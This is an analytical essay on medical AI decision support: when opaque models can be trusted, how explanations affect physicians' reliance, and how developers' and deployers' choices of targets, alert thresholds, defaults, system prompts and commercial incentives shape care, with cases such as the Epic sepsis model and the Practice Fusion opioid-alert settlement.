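A doctor can ask a radiologist to look at a scan again, and the radiologist is accountable for mistakes. A laboratory analyser can't be questioned or held accountable, but the laboratory regularly tests it with samples of known concentration, the doctor can send a fresh sample, and the laboratory is accountable for the results. This suggests that doctors need a way to check results and someone responsible for them, but don't need to be able to question whatever produced them.

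The study that Hanhart and Zohar rely on here supports the same conclusion. Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists using AI in three hospital departments. The radiologists in only one department investigated their disagreements with the AI, while those in the other two accepted or dismissed its output without examining it. Radiologists reading chest CT could scroll through neighbouring slices and compare earlier scans, but those reading a single hand X-ray had almost nothing to check against. The AI could not answer questions in any of the departments. AI does have one disadvantage compared with the analyser, because a fresh blood sample can expose a faulty measurement, but running the same scan through the same network will usually reproduce the mistake.

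A model can fail every patient of a certain kind in every hospital that uses it, whereas a tired radiologist's misses are scattered. Hanhart and Zohar cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an outside evaluation. Ibrahim and Hudson imagine a woman whose beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, hide the fast pulse that a sepsis model relies on. The model rates her as low risk, and it would be liable to make the same mistake with other patients on beta-blockers.

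Blood tests also have systematic errors. HbA1c, a standard test for diabetes, gives readings that are too low in people whose red blood cells die early. Doctors can still use the test because they know about this error and can order a different one. Systematic errors even have an advantage over errors caused by tiredness, since a developer who finds a systematic error can correct it everywhere at once.

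Neural networks differ from the HbA1c test in how people find their errors. Many doctors who order HbA1c don't understand how it works, but chemists do, so they can predict which patients will get misleading results. There may be nobody who understands a neural network well enough to do that. Testers have to look for its failures one patient group at a time, and they may not think of the right group. This seems to be the best argument for wanting systems that somebody can inspect, even if doctors can't.

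**Populations and persons.** Hanhart and Zohar write that high average accuracy "entails nothing" about whether a particular patient has been correctly classified. That is strictly true, but it is also true of every blood test and every drug trial. Doctors deal with it by combining a test's accuracy with what they know about the patient. The retinal screening system LumineticsCore, then called IDx-DR, caught 87.2% of patients with the disease in its main trial and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. If 10% of a clinic's patients have the disease, a patient with a negative result still has a 1.5% chance of having it:

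(0.1 × 0.128) / (0.1 × 0.128 + 0.9 × 0.907) = 0.015

If 30% have the disease, the chance is 5.7%. Neither figure is conclusive for this patient, but each is a good reason for acting one way or another.

A more serious difficulty is that accuracy can vary between kinds of patient. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs, using the records of 6,928 patients. The study estimated that following the model would have produced better outcomes overall than the clinicians' actual decisions. The advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems and those whose viable treatments varied widely, who are the patients for whom doctors most want help. A doctor who knew only the overall result would have relied on the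 model in the wrong cases. The researchers found the problem by comparing results across groups of patients, without having to explain any single recommendation.

The comparison with blood tests therefore supports relying on opaque software, provided that somebody has done the equivalent of the laboratory's work. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) write in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that trust in measuring instruments depends on their design and calibration, and on users' confidence that they work. Hanhart and Zohar are too strict to deny that validation, regulatory clearance and hospital adoption can together justify relying on an output for an individual patient. But they are right that clearance and adoption alone are weak grounds, especially when so few devices have evidence on patient outcomes.

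### Would explanations solve the problem?

An explanation is most useful if it helps doctors accept right advice and reject wrong advice. But it could instead just make the advice more persuasive, and average accuracy doesn't show which effect it had.

Suppose a doctor and a system disagree, only one of them is right, and the system is right in a share q of such cases. If an explanation raises the doctor's probability of accepting the system's answer by d, whether the answer is right or wrong, the doctor's accuracy in these cases changes by qd − (1 − q)d, or (2q − 1)d. With q = 0.8 and d = 0.1, accuracy rises by six percentage points, even though the doctor is no better at spotting errors. With q = 0.3 and the same d, accuracy falls by four points.

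This helps explain results that otherwise seem to conflict. Hanhart and Zohar describe a study by Gaube and colleagues in which visual explanations of correct advice made doctors working outside their specialty more accurate. They also describe an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Images showing that the model focused on clinically irrelevant features should have revealed the bias, but they recovered none of the lost accuracy. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that a model could be biased in this way.

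In an X-ray experiment (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, *Care to Explain?*, 2024), the type of explanation an AI gave affected physicians' performance and trust even when they were unaware of it. The 220 participants saw either a marked area of the image or more general reasoning with similar images from earlier patients (Health Imaging, *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*). Yi, one of the researchers, told Applied Radiology that those who saw the marked area tended to trust the AI faster, whether or not it was right (*Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*).

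Citations may lead doctors to accept a model's wrong answers, even though they might seem safer than highlighted images because doctors can read them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with passages from its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it and 34% if they didn't. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the model's answer and in 23 of 25 where they didn't.

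Those last numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. An unusually plausible wrong answer might both persuade doctors and make its citations look supportive. The physicians' reliance was also less foolish than the result suggests. In the 144 cases where they saw the citations as supportive and only one of the two, physician or model, was initially right, the model was right in 121. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 101, so they would have done better by always deferring to the model. Deferring hurt them in the 23 cases where the model was wrong, but resisting it led to more errors overall.

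In other studies, explanations helped or made little difference. Strong and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made doctors better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, researchers assigned 101 physicians to work without AI or with one of three forms of GPT-4 advice. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, according to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, though each group had 30 people or fewer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The last increase was not statistically significant.

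The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations had less consistent effects than whether the AI was right and clinicians' prior attitudes toward AI. Those attitudes influenced acceptance in 10 of 11 studies, so they probably matter more than the Vinas and intensive-care experiments suggested.

The record is mixed partly because an explanation can be accurate when the advice is wrong. A system might correctly point to a shadow on a lung but misidentify its cause. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that correct explanations of incorrect advice misled users into accepting it, and that explanations helped when they and the advice were both correct or both incorrect. But a doctor who could tell whether they matched in this way would already be able to judge the advice, and so would have little need for the explanation.

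Explanations can also misdescribe the system. Ibrahim and Hudson warn that common methods approximate a complex model with a simpler one, and the approximation can be unstable or unfaithful. Lack and colleagues warn that a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and they would discourage showing that reasoning to users as an explanation. That goes too far if step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists, since a doctor can check the reasoning against the scan regardless of how the model produced it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* likewise argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors working with AI more accurate.

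Doctors can sometimes improve on poor advice without any explanation of it. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 critical care physicians six complex cases in which the sepsis model often did badly. Its single recommendation matched the treatment an expert panel judged best in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Physicians who instead saw a list of options to avoid, meant to leave them more room for their own reasoning, chose it in 42.9%. When the single recommendation was poor, physicians often moved to a neighbouring treatment. But seeing a recommendation still made them more likely to choose exactly that treatment, to a similar degree whether it was good or bad.

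There is also a practical argument for explanations. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* points out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. Suppose doctors working alone are right 80% of the time. An opaque system is right 92% of the time but only half of them use it, while an interpretable one is right 88% of the time and 90% of them use it. If users always follow the system, overall accuracy is 86% with the opaque system and 87.2% with the interpretable one. A hospital therefore has good reason to care about what its doctors will accept. This doesn't show that they are right to refuse the opaque system, and better evidence of its accuracy might change their minds.

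### What accuracy cannot settle

Hardwig limits his argument to claims for which there is evidence, such as that a woman has breast cancer or that she has a certain chance of having it. Deciding how many healthy women a screening programme should call back to find one more cancer also requires a value judgement. Data can show how many false alarms each policy would cause, but not how much worry and how many biopsies an earlier diagnosis is worth. Someone has to make that judgement, and it may already be built into a system's alert threshold.

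The same problem arises with treatment. The sepsis model recommends the option with the lowest predicted risk of death in hospital. Even if every prediction were perfect, a patient might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of death for a better chance of living independently afterwards. A doctor has good grounds for relying on the model's risk predictions if they are well tested. But a doctor who also follows its recommendation accepts the developer's view that survival to discharge matters most, and testing the model's accuracy cannot show whether the patient agrees.

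## Which clinical decisions are made by a system's designers?

The developers of the sepsis treatment model chose its aim once, for every patient, and designers make other decisions about care in the same way. The table shows who usually makes each decision, although contracts vary.

| Design choice | Example | Who usually makes it | What the clinician can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to predict | Future cost, or future illness | Developer | The name of the score, which may not match its target |
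| Which data count | Whether antibiotic orders feed into a sepsis score | Developer picks the inputs; deployer matches them to its own records | Rarely anything |
| Alert threshold | Warn at a score of 6, or of 9 | Deployer, often starting from the developer's advice | That a warning appeared, but often not how close the call was |
| What appears first, and to whom | A red warning that interrupts, or a yellow one that waits | Developer and deployer | What appears, but not what the system held back |
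| Default order | Generic or branded drug | Deployer | Everything, though it is easy to accept without noticing |
| Hidden instructions to a language model | "Prefer low-cost options" | Developer, deployer or both | Usually nothing |

### What the system predicts

In the 2010s, many American health systems used a program that picked out patients for extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the program's scores with the medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one hospital.

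The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to it. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, they had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

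The researchers then trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the developer's choice of target had lowered α, the match between the adviser's aims and the doctor's. Doctors could not have discovered this by checking the original score against patients' later bills, because the score predicted cost accurately.

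Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, had a related problem with its first sepsis model, released in 2018. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when. This target is least accurate for patients with sepsis that doctors would otherwise miss, who would benefit most from a warning.

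Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Researchers at the University of Michigan found an AUROC of 0.63. One of them, Karandeep Singh, told Malcom that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and the two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

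Better definitions exist, but they give different results. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran Epic's second sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts without showing the scores to clinicians. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of the visits under the definition most common in research, 2.0% under the definition for public health surveillance, and 1.2% under one based on the government's measure of hospital quality. Epic chose the research definition as the model's target, so a hospital that buys the model to improve its official quality results gets a system trained to find a somewhat different group of patients.

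### Which data count

The first Epic model also used antibiotics as an input. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one possible reason for the model's poor results outside Epic's own tests. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards adds little. To measure the effect, Kamran and colleagues discarded every prediction made after treatment had begun, and the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, according to Dutta and colleagues.

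For the second model, released in 2022, Epic and its customers share these choices. Epic fixed the model's structure and inputs. The Massachusetts hospitals matched each input to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 of their patients' visits. The matching involved clinical assumptions. When a record had no entry for oxygen, the local version counted the patient as breathing ordinary air. That is usually a sensible guess, but a patient receiving unrecorded oxygen would probably get too low a score.

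Epic also advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count is not back yet. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and before a blood count was available, compared with 10% at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. These patients got no reliable prediction before sepsis set in. Their number depends partly on how fast a hospital draws and tests blood, which few doctors would think of when a screen shows no warning.

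### Where the threshold sits

Suppose a patient has sepsis with probability p. Acting on an alert brings a benefit B if the patient has sepsis and does harm H if not, through unnecessary antibiotics, extra tests and time taken from other patients. The expected gain from acting is

pB − (1 − p)H

which is positive when pB + pH > H, or

p > H/(H + B)

An alert threshold is set at H/(H + B), where H is the harm of a false alarm and B is the benefit of a correct one. A hospital that alerts at 10% is therefore treating the benefit of one correct alarm as equal to the harm of nine false ones (B = 9H). The ratio of B to H is three at a threshold of 25% and 49 at 2%.

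As with breast screening, no trial can supply this ratio. Whoever sets the threshold chooses a ratio, even if they think they are only adjusting a technical setting.

The 2021 Michigan study shows how much can depend on the choice. The researchers tested the first Epic model on 38,455 hospital stays, with an alert at a score of 6 or higher. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis that it flagged, was 33%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis that it did not flag, was 83%. Out of 1,000 patients of whom 70 have sepsis, such a model flags about 23 of the 70 (0.33 × 70) and misses about 47. It also flags about 158 of the 930 without sepsis (0.17 × 930), so only about one alert in eight is correct.

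The alerts helped less than even the figure of 23 suggests. In the Michigan data, only 7% of patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and without timely antibiotics. That is about five of the 70 patients with sepsis, and so about five of the 181 alerts.

The hospital could have caught more cases by lowering the threshold. The figures in the last column below are invented, based on the assumption that a lower threshold raises sensitivity to 60% and cuts specificity to 60%.

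| Per 1,000 patients, 70 with sepsis | Score of 6 (2021 study) | Lower threshold (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis flagged | 23 | 42 |
| Sepsis missed | 47 | 28 |
| False alarms | 158 | 372 |
| Net benefit if B = 9H | 49H | 6H |
| Net benefit if B = 20H | 302H | 468H |

At the lower threshold, the model finds 19 more patients with sepsis and raises 214 more false alarms, about 11 for each extra patient. Two people who agree on every fact about the model could still choose different thresholds, because one would accept 20 false alarms to find one more patient and the other would accept only nine.

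The rule oversimplifies by treating every false alarm as equally harmful. Frequent false alarms lead staff to ignore correct ones, so H grows as the threshold falls. The rule also needs a probability, which Epic's score is not. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. A hospital therefore has to work out from its own records what share of patients at each score had sepsis. It should look at patients just above the threshold, because the average for everyone flagged includes much sicker people and makes the threshold look more cautious than it is.

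A hospital also cannot avoid the value judgement by leaving the choice of threshold to a statistical formula. Dutta and colleagues report that a threshold score of 9 best balanced sensitivity and specificity. It caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all visits, so staff would have to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. A common formula for striking this balance maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. When 2.9% of patients have sepsis, 33 patients don't have it for each one who does, so a one-point gain in specificity prevents 33 false alarms for every extra case that a one-point gain in sensitivity would catch. By counting the two gains equally, the formula treats catching one case as worth 33 false alarms. That might be reasonable for sepsis, but the formula would use the same ratio for any equally common condition, however mild.

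### What has happened to the Epic model

The second model outperformed the first at every site and every threshold when Wong and colleagues compared them on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At Michigan, it flagged 60% of sepsis cases with a specificity of 83%. The first model had caught only 33% at the same specificity in a 2021 study. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough, but in the example above the second model would find 42 patients instead of 23 with no more false alarms.

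Most alerts are still false. When the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth in Ohio and 37 at Emory, so a patient with a score of 30 would set off an alert at only two of the four sites. Each site had tuned the model to its own patients, which makes the differences less arbitrary than they seem, but they mean that a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold.

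Epic accepts this. Its spokesperson told Vaidya, a health technology journalist, that the current model has built-in tools for adapting it to a site, and that Epic advises customers to validate it locally by testing it on their own patients before and during use. The second model is much more complex than the first, but outside researchers have tested it on hundreds of thousands of visits without needing to understand its inner workings. The fear that more complex models might be impossible for hospitals to test, raised in an editorial that Fierce Healthcare quoted in 2021, therefore now looks exaggerated.

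Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025 more than 100 organisations still used the original model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one. A doctor whose organisation uses the original may see a sepsis score that looks much like a neighbouring hospital's but is considerably less accurate, because of a decision about software versions.

Neither study of the new model measured whether it saves lives. Dutta and colleagues mention a before-and-after study in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from the first model. But that study identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff who were looking harder for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

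### What appears first, and what happens by default

A designer also decides who gets a warning and how hard it is to ignore. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes children's emergency departments where the alert interrupts a nurse, and clinicians then call a meeting about the patient. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silences further alerts for eight hours after the first. It greatly reduced the number of alerts, but if a patient got worse three hours after a dismissed alert, there would be no new alert for another five hours.

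The software in the Kenyan trial, AI Consult, checks a clinician's notes in the background and sorts its concerns by colour. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that a red prompt appears for a critical problem, a yellow one invites the clinician to click, and green means the software found nothing wrong. One clinician, Vyonne Njeri, was treating a baby for what looked like a cold when a yellow box prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri acted on the yellow box, but a busier colleague might not have clicked on it. Green can also reassure clinicians too much, since the software checks only the notes and can't flag a symptom that nobody typed.

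Default orders are the most visible of these choices, and they still have a large effect. One American health system changed its prescribing screen so that patients would get the generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked a box. In *Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System–Wide Redesign of Default Options Within the Electronic Health Record*, Patel, Day and colleagues (2016) found that the share of generic prescriptions rose from 75% to 98%. The new default presumably saved money and did patients little harm, so a designer's influence over treatment can be welcome.

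### Hidden instructions

A language-model product usually starts each conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or deployer that the user doesn't see. The prompt might direct the model to follow a certain country's guidelines or to favour cheap drugs. A hospital can rewrite these instructions in minutes, without retraining the model, and its doctors may never learn of the change.

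In a study published in *NEJM AI* in October 2026, Aran, Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues gave 20 general-purpose language models the notes from 200 American outpatient and emergency visits and had them write a care plan for each patient. They priced the plans at Medicare rates. According to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026), the models' plans averaged $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' own plans. Even the model with the lowest average recommended $209 of care per visit.

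Tests account for just under half of the $217 difference, costing $176 per visit for the models and $71 for the physicians. The physicians ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits, and the models added some in 45% to 79% of those, most often routine panels such as a blood count or cholesterol test. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) also evaluated systems built specifically for medicine, which did not recommend less care.

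A very low threshold for testing would produce plans like these. If H leaves out the price of a test and the worry and follow-up that a false positive causes, almost any chance of finding something justifies the test. The researchers also instructed the models to be cost-conscious, or extremely unwilling to spend money, which amounts to raising H. The recommended care became cheaper but still cost more than the physicians' plans. A deployer can therefore move the threshold by adding an instruction, though apparently not as far as it might want.

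Other studies found similar results. UCSF (2024) found that ChatGPT overprescribed in emergency care and that different prompts made its answers more accurate. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) found that the prompt affected how many preventive services the models rated as important for the same patient.

The physicians' plans are an imperfect standard for judging the models. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the physician had left out. But the physicians had examined the patients, and their notes may not record every reason for leaving out a test. The $217 therefore measures how much the models' choices differ from the physicians', and only an unknown part of it is waste. It would be spent only if doctors followed the models' advice.

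### Results that nobody chose

Probably no one at an AI company decided that models should order thyroid tests for people who don't need them. The researchers compare the pattern to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests to protect themselves from lawsuits, but a model can't be sued. The pattern may instead come from medical texts that list every possible test, or from training that rewards thorough answers. The researchers did not test either explanation.

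The habit is also hard to train away. Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained six models on more than 146,000 online conversations between patients and their clinicians, then had the models draft replies. The models tended to skip questions clinicians usually ask, such as when the pain started and how bad it is, and go straight to a diagnosis and a treatment.

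Drug recommendations show a similar pattern. In a study published in *Nature Health* in October 2026, Ueda and colleagues asked five models to recommend up to three approved products for a given disease and active ingredient. AGI's *I modelli IA tendono a consigliare i farmaci più visibili sul web* (2026) reports that they combined 123 pairs of disease and ingredient with 1,440 patient profiles to make 177,120 scenarios. Each pair had an average of 5.5 approved products, but a single one of them received 97.5% of the first recommendations.

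That figure is little cause for alarm in itself, because the profiles in each pair differed only in social and demographic details, and a model that gave rich and poor patients the same answer would score close to 100%. The real problem is that the models tended to favour brands, products that rank high in Google searches and those with their own Wikipedia page. They also sometimes recommended products that are no longer on sale.

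If American purchases followed the models' recommendations, the drugs for which the researchers had full price data would cost $55.6 million more a year, a rise of 1,019%. That implies a starting figure of only about $5.5 million, so the result is better evidence of the price difference between products than of the effect on the national drug bill. The simulation also omits much of what happens between the prescription and the purchase, when a pharmacist may substitute a generic.

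naTemat's *AI faworyzuje popularne leki. Konsekwencje dla pacjentów mogą być poważne* points out that the study found an association with online visibility and did not prove that visibility causes the recommendations. Branded drugs often have more web pages and a longer history than their generic competitors, and these influences are hard to separate. Nothing in the reported results suggests that drug companies paid for the models' preference. When the researchers told the models to favour generics or cheap products, the answers moved in that direction but still clustered on a few products.

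There is better evidence that training data, rather than a developer's decision, produced a preference for American guidelines. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* tested models from OpenAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France on 30 cases in which they could follow either an American or a non-American guideline. Each model followed the American guideline in 27 cases, and in 24 to 26 when the prompts were in French. The three companies are unlikely to have chosen this preference separately, but all three probably trained their models on large amounts of American text. For a radiologist in Lyon, the result is the same as if someone had written "follow American practice" into the hidden instructions.

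A single AI product can give inconsistent answers, and nobody chose that variation. *User Beware* tested six products with dosing questions about patients with poor kidney function. The answers agreed with the research literature 94% of the time for OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, and 28% for Google's Gemini, so a hospital that chooses between these products also influences doses, whether or not it realizes this. But when users repeated the same question to the same product, the daily dose varied by 50% on average for OpenEvidence and 469% for ChatGPT.

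A deliberate choice and an accident of training can do the same harm, but people have to look for them in different ways. If a developer chose a target or a hospital wrote a prompt, someone can explain the choice. But no design document records a preference for brands or American guidelines that a model picked up in training, so people have to test for it.

Once a developer learns of a bias, leaving it in place is a choice too. The developer of the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied probably never meant to disadvantage Black patients. When the researchers contacted the company, it found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried having the program predict a combination of cost and health, and the bias fell by 84%.

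## How do commercial incentives reach the patient's care?

The bias in the cost-prediction program was probably an accident, but a company can also choose a target, a threshold or a menu because someone is paying for the result. The threshold rule, H/(H + B), weighs the harm of a false alarm against the benefit of a correct one, and it shows what the money changes. If whoever sets the threshold also gains m (in the same units) each time a doctor follows the advice, and counts that gain, the threshold falls to

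(H − m)/(H + B)

If they instead bear a cost c each time, it rises to

(H + c)/(H + B)

With B = 9H, the best treatment threshold for the patient is a 10% risk. A seller with m = H/2 would recommend treatment at 5%, while an insurer with c = H would recommend it only at 20%. Both could use the same risk model, and no test of the model's accuracy would reveal the difference.

| What the money buys | Who pays | What the payer wants | What the clinician sees | Influence on care |
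|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alert in the patient's record | Drug company | More prescriptions | An unbranded prompt | Admitted in a criminal case |
| A free assistant | Advertisers | Prescribers' attention | Adverts and answers | Possible |
| A prediction of how long a patient will stay | Insurer | Fewer days of paid care | Often just the decision to end coverage | Alleged and denied |
| Help with notes and billing codes | Hospital or practice | Higher payment per visit | A draft note and suggested codes | Possible |
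| A tool that saves time | Hospital or practice | More patients per day | Finished text, sooner | Possible |

### The alert that a drug company paid for

Practice Fusion supplied electronic health records to tens of thousands of American clinicians, usually for free. It supported itself through drug advertising, as the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2020) explains. It also sold drug companies alerts that appeared in patients' records. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, describes how the company sold one to an opioid manufacturer. The document does not name the manufacturer, but Brouwer's *Criminal Conspiracy Alleged By Vermont Prosecutors Involved Purdue Pharma* identified it as the maker of OxyContin.

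The talks began in autumn 2013 and at first included a tool to screen patients for risk of opioid abuse, but the companies dropped that idea. By March 2015, the manufacturer was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses of its main extended-release opioid, a highly addictive painkiller. Practice Fusion offered an alert based on the manufacturer's "brand objectives". These included reaching patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable for the manufacturer.

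A Practice Fusion employee estimated that the alert would bring in 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue, or roughly $3,000 to $4,000 per patient. The employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. The company also included a research study in the deal, partly to make the deal look like a medical project.

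Under the March 2016 contract, the manufacturer paid $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past records. The contract stated that the project would follow evidence-based guidelines and would not encourage use of the manufacturer's products.

The manufacturer's marketing staff helped design the alert. In January 2016, its director of e-marketing asked for a box that doctors could tick when they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid, hoping it would make them reconsider the patient's therapy. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience of treating pain or prescribing extended-release opioids, approved a version that listed them as a treatment. That March, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published guidelines that preferred other treatments for chronic pain and advised doctors who did start opioids to choose immediate-release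 drugs at the lowest effective dose. Staff at both companies read the guidelines while developing the alert but did not incorporate the recommendations.

The program went live on 6 July 2016 with three linked prompts. One encouraged the clinician to record a pain score from 0 to 10. Another suggested a detailed pain questionnaire if the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The last called for a treatment plan and offered an alphabetical menu that listed opioids, including extended-release ones, alongside physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers and surgery. Nothing on the menu was false. But after the earlier prompts had drawn attention to the patient's pain, the menu gave the same standing as any other option to a drug whose label reserved it for patients whom other treatments had failed.

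By the end of November 2016, the alerts had appeared during 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 clinicians. They appeared about 230 million times before Practice Fusion removed them in spring 2019. In December 2016, the company told the manufacturer that prescribing was shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. It also reported that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterwards, the lowest share among the treatments it compared, though doctors may have given these drugs to patients whose pain was harder to treat. One of the manufacturer's lawyers considered pausing the program, but it continued for more than two years.

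### How much the alert changed

Practice Fusion admitted the payment, its purpose and the marketers' part in the design. It also admitted that clinicians who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. In the criminal charges, the US Department of Justice (2020) inferred from this difference that the alerts caused tens of thousands of extra prescriptions. That number is not in the admitted facts, and it is uncertain because clinicians who received the alerts may have had more patients in pain to begin with. A poster by the two companies reported that opioids' share of the recorded care plans fell from 33.1% to 20.2% during the program, although it counted care plans rather than prescriptions.

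Even 99,000 extra prescriptions would be only one for every 2,300 alerts, which no doctor could notice in their own practice. The effect could still be worth buying for the manufacturer, which paid less than half a cent per alert for the whole program.

In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, which the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* breaks down into a criminal fine of $25.4 million, forfeiture of nearly $1 million and civil settlements of $118.6 million. The civil settlements also covered claims that the company had misrepresented what its software could do and had taken kickbacks for thirteen other sponsored alerts. Those claims remain allegations, so the case establishes paid influence over only one alert.

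The company avoided trial through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend the charges while the defendant meets certain conditions. One condition required an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it. Two years later, *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022), from the US Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont, reported prosecutors' allegations that Practice Fusion had not given the organisation enough access to information and witnesses, and had failed to replace it when it resigned. Practice Fusion denied breaching the agreement, but paid $200,000 and accepted an eleven-week extension.

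### Adverts beside the answers

An internal Practice Fusion email from April 2014 warned that a sponsor's influence over clinical decisions had legal implications, and contrasted it with a banner advert, which could also affect prescribing. Assistants funded by advertising depend on that distinction. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, is free to American clinicians and funded by adverts, many of them sold to drug companies. The company says that advertisers do not influence the tool's answers.

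If that is true, a sponsor cannot edit the advice itself, as the opioid manufacturer did. But a doctor who reads an impartial comparison of two drugs next to an advert for one of them may still choose the advertised drug more often, and companies presumably buy the space because they expect this. The funding could also affect the answers without any sponsor asking for it. A developer that sells adverts earns more when doctors ask more questions, so it has a reason to prefer answers that bring them back, and a confident answer may do that better than an admission that the evidence is poor.

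These effects are possible but unproven, and each needs its own test. Researchers could test whether advertising changes the answers by asking the assistant the same questions before, during and after a drug's advertising campaign. They would have to repeat each question many times because the answers vary. To test whether the adverts change prescribing, the company would have to show them to a random half of its users and compare the two groups' prescriptions. OpenEvidence's accuracy on kidney dosing suggests that advertising and accuracy can coexist, although an advertiser has little to gain from a wrong dose and much more from an answer that favours its drug over another acceptable one.

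### The prediction that may end a stay

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US government's programme mainly for older people. The government pays them largely per member, so a plan generally keeps what it does not spend on care. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages patients' stays for these plans in nursing and rehabilitation facilities. Its tool nH Predict compares a patient with about six million others in its database and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay.

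In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth over the tool. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer decided he could safely go home two and a half weeks after his doctor ordered physical therapy, although his therapist's notes still described weak and paralysed muscles. He stayed for another year, until his death, at a cost of about $150,000. The complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the tool's predictions, and told employees not to share the tool's reports with doctors or patients.

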